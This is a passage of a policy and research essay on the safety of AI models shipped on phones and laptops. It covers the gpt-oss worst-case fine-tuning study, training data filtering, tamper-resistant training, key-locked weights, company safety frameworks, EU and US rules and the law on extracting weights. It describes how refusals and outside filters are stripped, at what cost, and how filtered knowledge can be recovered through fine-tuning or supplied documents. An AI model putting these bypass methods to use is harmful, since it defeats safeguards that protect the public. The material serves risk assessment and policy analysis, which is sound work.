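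This risk may be larger for Apple, which says that all its new models "shared a common initial foundation" before it specialized them for different uses. Models of such different sizes can't all have the same weights, so Apple could mean that some of them share weights, or only that they share data and early training methods. If AFM 3 Core does share weights with Apple's own server models, it could reveal more about them than about Gemini, and hidden behaviors could pass between them more easily. Apple would also gain less from Lee and colleagues' method, because a student that starts from the shared weights could keep abilities that Apple had tried to remove.

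The origin of that foundation matters to Google too. MacRumors reports that Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its customers. His statement doesn't rule out that Apple started from a model Google built but never released. Apple also hasn't said which Gemini models it used, how many outputs it collected, or whether it trained on text alone or on probabilities too. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* describes all five models in the family as distilled from Gemini, while Subramanya's remark covered four and left out Cloud Pro.

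## Testing and limiting a model that may become public

Someone who copies a model's weights can try to bring out anything the model has learned, even if the official version won't show it. Most safety tests only measure how often the finished model refuses harmful requests. This gives the developer a fair idea of how the official copy will behave on customers' phones, but not of what an altered copy could do.

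A model's test scores can change a lot after further training. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models with about 120 and 20 billion parameters. On one set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the larger model scored zero because it refused to answer. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI, before the release, trained away the model's refusals and improved its ability in biology. The altered model beat the human experts, who scored about 20%.

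### Refusals and filters

Refusals come from fine-tuning, so more fine-tuning can remove them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers consistently undo even the best safety training within dozens of steps, each a single adjustment of the weights. People have already made thousands of modified versions of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost at only about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, a very capable open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI.

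Fine-tuning on harmless data also sometimes weakens a model's refusals, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). A company that adapts a phone model for its own app could therefore accidentally make it less safe.

Filters outside the model are even easier to remove. For example, Apple runs separate safety models alongside AFM 3 Core Advanced, but someone who copied Core Advanced to their own computer could run it without them.

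Refusals and filters still prevent some misuse, since many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). But most users don't need the skill because one expert can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download, as Tse and colleagues point out.

### Worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

In *worst-case fine-tuning*, a developer trains its own model to be as harmful as possible before releasing it, then measures what the altered model can do. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They tested only the larger model and relied mainly on reinforcement learning:

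1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it did about as well as before on general tests.
2. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it public and private sets of biology questions. They also had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into laboratory protocols for gpt-oss to find.
3. For hacking, they gave it a computer terminal with security tools and trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

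They compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with o3, which OpenAI offers only as a hosted model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

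The hacking training raised the model's score on the professional puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and left it below o3's. No model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. gpt-oss would need an estimated 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly or giving up on good approaches, which more hacking practice didn't fix. A later model that is better at long tasks might therefore become much better at hacking without any special training.

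According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in either field.

The researchers acknowledge several weaknesses. Their training data was fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They used simple tools and didn't put back the biology text that OpenAI had removed from the original training data, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. But they also didn't fine-tune the rival open models, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it probably was.

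The comparison with o3 is more questionable. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an attacker could get from the hosted model through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into parts that look harmless. But OpenAI can notice and ban someone who does this. A downloadable model only as good as o3 would still give that person something new, because OpenAI could not monitor their use or cut it off. OpenAI also had a conflict of interest, because it wanted to release the model and decided for itself what counted as passing.

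Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab reported its own fine-tuning study for its open-weight model Inkling in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It also ran a broad set of internal tests and gave four outside organizations early access. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed. The company also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, or the ease of customizing it, might make a harmful ability easier to use, which a test score wouldn't reveal.

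### Marginal risk and its baseline

Thinking Machines Lab's conclusion is about *marginal risk*, the harm that a release adds beyond what people can already do. Let $A$ be the set of models and other tools available today, and $H(A)$ the harm one expects people to do with them. The marginal risk of releasing a model $m$ is then

$$M(m) = H(A \cup \{m\}) - H(A)$$

If anyone can already download an equally capable model, $M(m)$ is close to zero, whether the developer publishes the new one or somebody leaks it.

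The size of $M(m)$ depends on how good the available open-weight models are. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that these models lag 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A newer summary, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), puts the lag at "only several months".

The lag between open-weight and closed models varies by task. Vonk describes tests that Anthropic published in September 2026, in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for public release about five months earlier, succeeded in 56. That difference could be due to chance. On a harder test, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.3's predecessor scored zero. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can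 lack oversight* reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot claims its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the best closed models overall but beats some of them at rebuilding software projects.

There is less evidence for models that run on consumer hardware. Hassabis's figure of six months to a year for very small models is only one developer's forecast. In Nixon and colleagues' tests, the open model that needed a good graphics card did far better than the phone-sized one, so the lag probably depends greatly on the hardware.

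An attacker who wants help with a break-in can rent a server and run GLM-5.3, so a leaked phone model adds almost nothing. It could add more for work such as sending spam, which needs a model that is cheap to run on many ordinary machines. The leaked model should therefore be compared with the best model that each kind of attacker can get and afford to run.

### How a moving baseline excuses each release

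Each new release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If $A_0$ is the set of tools available at the start and $A_k$ the set after $k$ releases, the marginal risks add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big[H(A_k)-H(A_{k-1})\big] = H(A_n)-H(A_0)$$

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 out of 100 on a test of some dangerous ability, and everyone agrees a score of 70 would be unacceptable. Developers follow a rule that lets them release a model if it scores no more than 3 points above the best one already available. After ten releases, the best score could be 70 even though every developer followed the rule. Five developers who each released two models a year could reach that score in twelve months.

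Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say developers should consider absolute risk too. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work for Z.AI, recommend periodically reviewing whether the overall trend calls for a different threshold. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, then more widely through an API, and finally as downloadable weights. This gave defenders some time to prepare but did not make the published weights less capable.

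A developer could instead compare every release with the tools that existed on a fixed date. That stops the baseline from moving, but after a few years, abilities that people have had for a long time still count against a new model. An absolute limit seems better, with marginal risk considered only for models below it. If developers all use only the marginal test, nothing stops one of them from crossing the limit first. Developers will object that holding back a model achieves little once a competitor has crossed the limit, and in that case they may be right.

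### Filtering the training data

A stranger can't extract knowledge that the model never learned. Lee and colleagues found that one way to get close to this is to remove a capability and then distill the result into a new model. A more direct way is to leave the dangerous text out of the training data.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering text related to biological threats out of training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, some with filtering and some without. A keyword search first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats, about 8% of the main training text. An optional second step used a small classifier to select which flagged documents to keep, and took less than 1% as much computing as the training. The strictest filter skipped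 this step and removed every flagged document.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. Their performance on biological threats was harder to measure. The standard test has four answers per question, so guessing should score 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a version that scored each possible answer separately, on which the filtered models did no better than chance.

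The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 documents about the filtered subject. They trained on each document twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted the entire attack, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, that costs about $100, so computing costs will not deter attackers. Good data is probably the larger obstacle. The researchers used a public dataset and tests that cost more than $200,000 to create. They think an attacker might have to find experts and spend tens of thousands of dollars to collect similar material on a truly dangerous subject.

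An attacker can also get around filtering without fine-tuning the model. In the study, filtered models could use a scientific abstract containing the answer when it was included in the prompt. An attacker could therefore connect such a model to a search tool, although someone who can find the right paper can also read it without the model's help.

OpenAI had less success with filtering. It roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose training data had no such reduction. A model trained on half the documents about a subject still has many chances to learn the main facts, so a filter probably has to remove nearly all of those documents.

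Filtering training data may also work only for some dangers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise scientific knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive text. Hacking is a difficult case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Removing text about software flaws from the training data of a coding model such as Microsoft's MAI Code 1.1 Flash would probably make the model worse at fixing them.

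### Tamper-resistant training

A developer who has already trained a model can try to make its weights hard to alter. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that text about a forbidden subject disrupts its internal calculations. Other methods simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and reward the model for withstanding it.

The results have been poor. According to Casper and colleagues, inventors of these defences often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but even the best fail within several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Tse and colleagues cite attacks that restored supposedly forgotten knowledge by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking quickly stopped working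 when they fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats.

Circuit breaking helped with the weakness in filtering by stopping models from using dangerous text in the prompt. But an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text defeated every combination of defences tested. These defences are worth adding if they don't make the product worse, but a developer shouldn't ship a model that would be unsafe if they failed.

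### Locking a capability behind a key

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel et al., June 2026) proposes publishing one set of weights that contains both public and private capabilities. The private ones work only if the user has a secret key, a list of weights to swap with one another. In the paper's experiments, the key rearranges about 5% of the model's weights.

Let $\theta$ be the published weights and $C_K(\theta)$ the same weights after the swaps. The developer first trains both arrangements on ordinary text. The swappable weights learn only from the keyed arrangement, so the public model learns to rely on the other 95%. The developer then freezes that 95% and trains the swappable weights on private data to minimize

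$$L = L_{\text{private}}\big(C_K(\theta)\big) + \beta\, D\big(p_{\text{before}} \,\|\, p_{\text{after}}\big)$$

The first term is the keyed model's error on the private data. The second measures how much the public model's predictions have changed since this stage began, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes that change.

The method worked well in small models. A model with 650 million parameters learned Spanish in its keyed form, while its public form didn't improve. Another, with 180 million parameters, memorized 400 fictional biographies that its public form could not recall. Even an attacker with 90% of the key recovered almost nothing. Training took about 5% more computing when the developer trained the keyed arrangement only on every twentieth step.

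In another attack, the researchers fine-tuned the public form on half the biographies, and it recalled none of the other half. But one invented person's salary gives no clue to another's, whereas facts in a real science are connected, so learning some could help an attacker recover others. An attacker with enough Spanish text could also teach the public form Spanish directly instead of recovering the hidden Spanish. El Feghali and colleagues offer no proof of security and acknowledge that they tried only a few attacks on small models.

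The method is a poor fit for phones. If the private capability has to work offline, the phone must hold the key, and the phone's owner can try to extract it just as they could a decryption key. If the developer gives the key only to vetted customers, one leak unlocks every copy of the model. The key for a billion-parameter model is about 17 kilobytes, small enough to email, and the developer can't change it in copies people have already saved.

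### Tests for 3 billion and 20 billion parameters

Even a small developer can afford the basic tests. If the computing time for O'Brien and colleagues' attack grows in proportion to model size, the attack would take about 15 chip-hours on a 3-billion-parameter model and 99 on a 20-billion-parameter one. At $3 per chip-hour, trying 20 settings would cost about $900 for the smaller model and $6,000 for the larger. The actual cost depends on the model's design and how much data the tester uses.

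| Test or safeguard | 3 billion parameters | 20 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Train away refusals and repeat the safety tests | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune on dangerous subjects, with many settings | Yes | Yes |
| Give the altered model documents and a search tool | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning with software tools, as for gpt-oss | Only if cheaper tests give worrying results | Yes |
| Testing by outside specialists | Only if cheaper tests give worrying results | Yes |
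| Filter the training data | Worth doing in the next training run | Plan before training starts |

The larger model needs the expensive tests mainly because it may be able to carry out long tasks with tools, which the phone-sized model in Nixon and colleagues' study could not. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous abilities more in larger models. Testing a 20-billion-parameter model probably doesn't justify the full budget that OpenAI assumed an attacker would spend on a model six times the size, but a few hours of fine-tuning would not reveal what the smaller model can do.

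A phone uses only part of Apple's Core Advanced model at a time, but someone who copied the whole file to a larger computer could try to use more of it at once. A worst-case test should therefore cover the full model, not just the part that Apple's software selects.

A developer with a larger and a smaller version of a model can test the larger one first. OpenAI tested only the 120-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss, which was a reasonable way to set an upper limit on what the 20-billion-parameter version could do. This works less well if the smaller model had different training data or a different teacher model.

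The cost of filtering depends more on the amount of text than on the size of the model. O'Brien and colleagues' filtering took about a day and a half on 80 chips, which would cost roughly $8,600 at the same price. Filtering 20 times as much text would cost about $170,000. This expense is easier to justify before training than after, because a developer who finds a dangerous ability in a finished model may have to retrain it from scratch.

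A model that barely passes these tests when it ships may fail them a year later. Casper and colleagues note that a little fine-tuning, or more time to reason, can make a model much more capable than advertised, and attackers will keep finding better methods after the weights have leaked.

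## How safety frameworks and regulation treat models shipped on devices

Tests can show what an altered copy of a model could do, but someone still has to decide what level of dangerous capability is unacceptable. Several AI companies have done this in *safety frameworks*, published policies that tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Governments have added their own rules. Most of these documents focus on models in data centres and contain little or nothing about closed models shipped inside phones.

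Safety frameworks may still indirectly limit which models can ship on devices. If a framework requires a developer to protect the weights of any model above a certain capability from theft, the developer can't ship such a model without breaking its own policy, because it can't guarantee that protection on hardware its customers own. This is an inference, and it fits some of the documents much better than others.

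### What developers have promised

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and any distilled model that turns out to be unexpectedly capable. A model that reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry, in hacking, or in AI self-improvement needs strong security against theft of its weights. The framework also lists releasing the weights as a change that can make an earlier safety assessment out of date, so passing an assessment as a hosted model is not enough to clear a model for release on devices.

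OpenAI's release of gpt-oss fits the reading that the High capability threshold is a ceiling, since the company published the weights only after concluding that even a maliciously fine-tuned version stayed below it. But OpenAI can raise that ceiling, because it reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends a security level for each dangerous capability. The levels come from the research organization RAND and range from 1 (enough to stop amateurs) to 5 (enough to stop the most capable states). For a model that could help significantly with weapons of mass destruction or major cyberattacks, Google recommends level 2, which should stop most opportunistic professionals.

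Consumer devices would struggle to meet even this modest-sounding standard. Hobbyists copied Gemini Nano from Chrome, apparently without having to defeat any protection, so that release would have failed even level 1. A recent phone with good hardware protection might do better. However, RAND's levels describe how well an organization guards its own systems, and a phone maker would have to protect the model equally well on every phone it sold.

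Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from February 2025, covers the company's most capable models. If Microsoft rates one as high risk, it must protect the weights from most criminal groups and from insiders. Phi Silica and Mu are probably far too weak to get that rating. MAI Code 1.1 Flash deserves a closer look, because coding skill carries over to hacking and Microsoft puts the model's weights on customers' PCs.

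Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy similarly required the company to secure the weights of models above a certain level of capability against most attackers, though not against the most sophisticated states. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The company sells hosted access to Claude and ships no phone model, so in practice it has not faced the conflict between securing weights and putting them on users' devices.

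Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, set the most explicit limit, probably because Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama models at the time. Meta said it would not release a model it rated "high" risk and would stop developing one it rated "critical". It has since written the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which Tse and colleagues cite as an example of a developer acknowledging that methods for monitoring open-weight models after release are still undeveloped.

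Apple does not appear to have published a framework of this kind. In July 2024 it joined the White House's voluntary commitments, which asked companies to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". AFM 3 Core is proprietary but arguably not unreleased, since Apple has put it on customers' phones. The lack of a framework probably matters little for a 3-billion-parameter model. It would matter more if Apple could one day fit a much more capable model on a phone, because Apple has not publicly promised to keep models above any threshold on its servers.

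None of the five published frameworks has a separate rule for closed models on devices. The ceiling follows fairly directly from the security requirements of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and from Meta's old release rule. But each company wrote its own thresholds, decides for itself whether a model has crossed them, and can change them.

### How much training brings a model under the law

Legislators mostly classify models by the amount of arithmetic used in training, which is a cruder measure than capability. European Commission guidelines from 2025 generally treat a model that generates text as a *general-purpose AI model* if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses "systemic risk". California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at $10^{26}$.

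A common estimate of the operations needed is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Dividing each threshold by $6N$ gives the amount of text a developer would need to reach it.

| Parameters | Tokens to reach $10^{23}$ | Tokens to reach $10^{25}$ | Tokens to reach $10^{26}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 5.6 trillion | 556 trillion | 5,556 trillion |
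| 20 billion | 0.8 trillion | 83 trillion | 833 trillion |
| 137 billion | 0.1 trillion | 12 trillion | 122 trillion |

In 2025, Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on that much text would count as general-purpose, but its training compute would be about a fifteenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A 137-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount would pass that threshold if it used more than about 46 billion of its parameters, roughly a third, for each token. If it used only a tenth of them, it would need about 122 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

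Distillation hardly changes the result. The EU counts the computing that goes into making synthetic training data, at roughly two operations per active parameter for each token. If a teacher with 400 billion active parameters wrote a trillion tokens for its student, that would add

$$2 \times (4\times10^{11}) \times 10^{12} = 8\times10^{23}$$

operations, or 8% of the systemic-risk threshold. The student could learn a lot from a very capable teacher and still look small to a regulator. Pruning is different. A pruned model inherits weights from the larger one, so the larger model's training would probably count too.

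### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act applies when a company places a model on the EU market. Its introductory text lists online access, direct downloads and physical copies as ways to do this. A company also places its own model on the market when it builds the model into a product it sells in the EU. Apple, Google and Microsoft therefore can't avoid the Act by bundling a model with an operating system.

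The basic duties of a general-purpose model's provider are to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two if the developer also publishes the model's weights and describes its architecture and use. Microsoft's Aion Instruct, which has an MIT licence, could qualify. Phi Silica and AFM 3 Core could not, even if somebody leaked them, because the exemption depends on the licence.

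Models with systemic risk lose the open-source exemption, and their providers must ensure "adequate" cybersecurity for the model itself. Besides models that qualify because of computing, the Commission can designate others based on factors that include how many users they have. This is one of the few provisions in any of these rules under which being on a billion phones would matter, although a large number of users would presumably not be enough reason to designate a proofreading model.

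The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, from July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Its security commitment applies only to models with systemic risk, and it exempts those less capable than some model that anyone can already download. For the rest, developers commit to protecting the weights until they make them publicly available for download or securely delete them.

Under the Code's security text, a developer's duty to protect a model's weights ends when it makes them publicly available for download. If it ships the same weights on every phone but keeps them closed, the duty continues, even though it can't protect them there. The security text alone therefore sets, oddly, a stricter ceiling for a closed phone model than for an open-weight one. Other parts of the Code do limit publication, since signatories must judge whether a model's overall risk is acceptable before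 releasing it.

A signatory's model is exempt from this commitment if it is less capable than the best downloadable model, a threshold that rises each time somebody publishes a stronger one. The small models that developers ship today are well below it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires a developer that has trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and earns over $500 million a year to publish a safety framework and follow it. This gives the voluntary frameworks some legal force. The state can fine a company for shipping a model that its own framework rules out, although the company can revise the framework if it publishes its reasons.

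The framework must describe how the developer secures "unreleased" weights against theft, but the law sets no minimum level of security and doesn't define "unreleased". A developer could argue that weights on customers' phones are released, so this requirement doesn't cover them. It could also argue that they are unreleased because it never offered them for download, but it would then have to explain how it protects them. The law also requires developers to report thefts of weights, but only those that lead to death or injury. Copying a model from a phone and posting it online would not by itself trigger a report.

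New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. This was a rare attempt to regulate a small model because of the model it was distilled from. The governor signed the bill on the understanding that amendments would bring it much closer to California's law.

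### US export controls on weights

Exporting a phone also exports the model weights on it. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first export control on model weights in its AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the control covered closed-weight models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, and officials would normally refuse a licence to export them.

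The rule exempted published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that technology counts as published when it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, so open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen qualified automatically. A closed model shipped on phones would probably not qualify, since the terms of such products usually forbid copying.

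AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the text, includes an exception that let companies headquartered in certain listed countries receive controlled weights without a licence if they stored them in a facility that met set security guidelines. The exception would not have covered weights stored on a customer's device. For weights produced outside the US, the rule also covered fine-tuned or quantized versions, so compressing a model to fit on a phone would not have exempted it.

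This rule came closer than any other public rule to an outright ban on shipping powerful closed models on devices. It never affected a phone, because no phone model comes near $10^{26}$ operations and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally removed the classification for weights on November 19, 2026. The new rule covers chips and remote access to them.

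### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

By then, Commerce had restricted two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without using that classification. On June 12, 2026, it sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic then needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, access to either model.

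The government had apparently learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic complied but objected, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that the technique it had reviewed found only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It could not check every user's nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. On June 26, Commerce let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it withdrew the controls entirely. The models had been offline for 18 days.

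Anthropic could obey such an order within hours because it hosted both models. A phone maker could delete a model with an update, but the model would remain on phones that were switched off or had updates blocked, and with anyone who had saved a copy. Selling the model only to some customers wouldn't work either. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, with some safeguards lifted in Mythos. Because Anthropic hosts the models, it can offer one to the public and the other to a few organizations. If it had shipped Fable on laptops, anyone who extracted the weights and removed the safeguards would have had something very close to Mythos.

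Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using a hosted model is probably not an export, because users receive only answers, not the weights. Mayer Brown says three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, support the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the order on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

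Giving someone the weights, however, probably does count as releasing technology, according to Harvard Law Review. The government would therefore have a stronger case for restricting a closed model on phones than it had against Fable, but the restriction would be much less likely to work. The developer might still invoke an exception for widely disseminated software, which is a plausible defence even for Anthropic, according to Harvard Law Review. It is unclear how that exception applies to a file that millions of people have but may not copy.

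Device makers may also face controls from China. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Under such restrictions, companies such as PrismML, which compressed a version of Alibaba's Qwen to run on an iPhone, could keep using the versions they had already downloaded but might not get newer ones.

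### A closed model on a billion phones

US officials had already considered what makes weights public. In 2024 the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, published a report on powerful models with "widely available" weights, as President Biden's executive order on AI required. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the report is now mainly of historical interest.

The NTIA report's background chapter explains "widely available" weights through three consequences: people can customize the model in ways the developer didn't plan, the developer can no longer control or see how they use it, and they can run it on their own computers. The chapter gives no threshold in downloads or users. The NTIA also cites GitHub, a site for sharing code, which pointed out that even material posted publicly is obscure by default. How widely available it becomes depends on whether people find it and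 share it.

A closed model on a billion phones fits this description only in part. Its users already run it on their own hardware, and the developer may see little of what they do with it. But they can't customize it freely unless someone extracts the weights, and until then the developer can still update or delete the official copy. The weights are on every one of these phones but aren't widely available, though a single leak could make them so.

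The NTIA report would not cover AFM 3 Core, because it gives models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as an example of what it excludes. Core Advanced is larger, at 20 billion parameters, but the report would cover it only if it were also dangerous enough to meet the executive order's definition.

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 defines open-weight models more clearly, as those whose parameters are "publicly available for download". It covers only those that approach or match the best models in some dangerous field. Phone models meet neither condition. Apple doesn't offer AFM 3 Core for download, for example, and the model struggles with basic maths, so it is far from the frontier.

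Its reasoning applies to on-device models better than its definition does. Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh four things: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after a well-resourced attacker has fine-tuned it, and how well society could cope with the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three outweigh the fourth. They argue that an open-weight model should cross it at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because publishing the weights exposes the model to every kind of user at once. The same argument applies to a closed model on a phone if one assumes that its weights will leak.

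They then sort models into three zones. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even after someone modifies the model, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage the release, for example by giving access only to vetted researchers or hosting the model while testing continues. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release. If the weights are already public when a model turns out to belong in the red zone, other people have to deal with the consequences.

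Most of the yellow-zone measures don't suit a consumer device. A phone maker can't vet everyone who buys a phone, and sending the model to 1% of phones first would reveal bugs but give little protection, since an attacker needs only one phone to extract the weights. The phone maker can still host models, so if it adopted these zones it would ship its green models and keep its yellow ones on servers. This limit on what can ship is stricter than the one in most company frameworks, which require strong protection for the weights only once a model reaches a high level of danger.

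## Legal limits on extracting and reusing weights

Safety laws and export controls apply mainly to developers. If someone copies a model from a device, the developer has to use other areas of law against the people who copy, share or use it.

Suppose a developer ships an encrypted language model on a laptop. A buyer accepts the licence when setting up the machine, then decrypts the model and posts it on a model-sharing site. A company downloads it, fine-tunes it and sells a customer-service product built on it. The developer could sue the buyer, the host or the company over the licence, copyright, trade secrets or the broken encryption. Courts have decided very few cases about who may copy weights, so lawyers mostly reason from cases about software, song lyrics and websites.

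### The licence

Some companies' terms explicitly forbid extraction. Google's *ML Kit GenAI API Additional Terms of Service*, which cover developers whose apps use Gemini Nano, ban attempts to extract or replicate any part of the service, including its weights. Google's general terms, which cover everyone else, ban reverse engineering its models to get at trade secrets, except where the law allows it. Apple's (2024) agreement for test versions of its software bans decrypting or reverse engineering the software, or otherwise trying to work out its source code. A buyer could argue that weights aren't source code, so a developer is safer if its licence mentions weights by name.

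The licence probably binds the buyer in this case because they clicked to accept it. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) explains that most US courts enforce online terms if the user had reasonable notice of them.

A US court might still refuse to enforce this term. Under a doctrine called *preemption*, federal copyright law overrides state-law claims, sometimes including contract claims, that would create something equivalent to copyright. This can apply even to material that copyright doesn't protect. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the terms that came with software, reasoning that a contract affects only the two parties to it. In 2022, an appeals court in New York rejected a claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, that Google had breached its terms by copying its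 transcriptions. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that it was in effect claiming a copyright. In 2024, a federal judge in California similarly rejected an attempt by the social network X to use its terms to stop a company from collecting public posts.

A developer that doesn't own a copyright in its weights is in much the same position as Genius. It might have a stronger claim against the buyer for extracting the model than for posting it, since extraction is less like ordinary copying. But courts also disagree about such claims. One appeals court refused to enforce a ban on decompiling software in 1988, and another enforced a ban on reverse engineering in 2003.

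In the EU, the Software Directive lets a lawful user decompile a program when this is necessary to make other software work with it, whatever the licence says. Google's *Terms & Privacy* (2025) for ML Kit treats models as software and lifts its ban on reverse engineering where the law doesn't allow such a ban. The decompilation exception wouldn't help the buyer, who published the model instead of writing compatible software.

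Even if the developer wins, it may recover little. Contract damages normally cover its loss, which is hard to prove for a model that comes free with a laptop. An individual may also be unable to pay a large award.

The buyer's licence doesn't bind the host or the company, because neither accepted it. Henderson and Lemley note that people regularly repost models with the licence changed or missing. The company may have accepted the same terms for its own laptops, but a ban on extracting a model doesn't obviously cover downloading one that somebody else extracted. The developer would have a better case if the company had paid the buyer to break the licence.

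### Copyright

Copyright binds everyone, including people who never agreed to a contract. If the developer owned a copyright in the weights, a buyer who posted them would infringe it, and so would a company that copied them. If the developer complained, a site hosting the file would have to remove it or risk liability.

Henderson and Lemley think the developer probably owns no such copyright in the United States, where a work needs a human author. In 2023, the US Copyright Office said that someone who only gives an AI system a prompt is generally not the author of the output, because the system determines the details. The same reasoning may apply to weights, since engineers choose the training data and method but an automatic process sets the billions of numbers. US copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and a model's weights are arguably a very long procedure for turning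 inputs into outputs.

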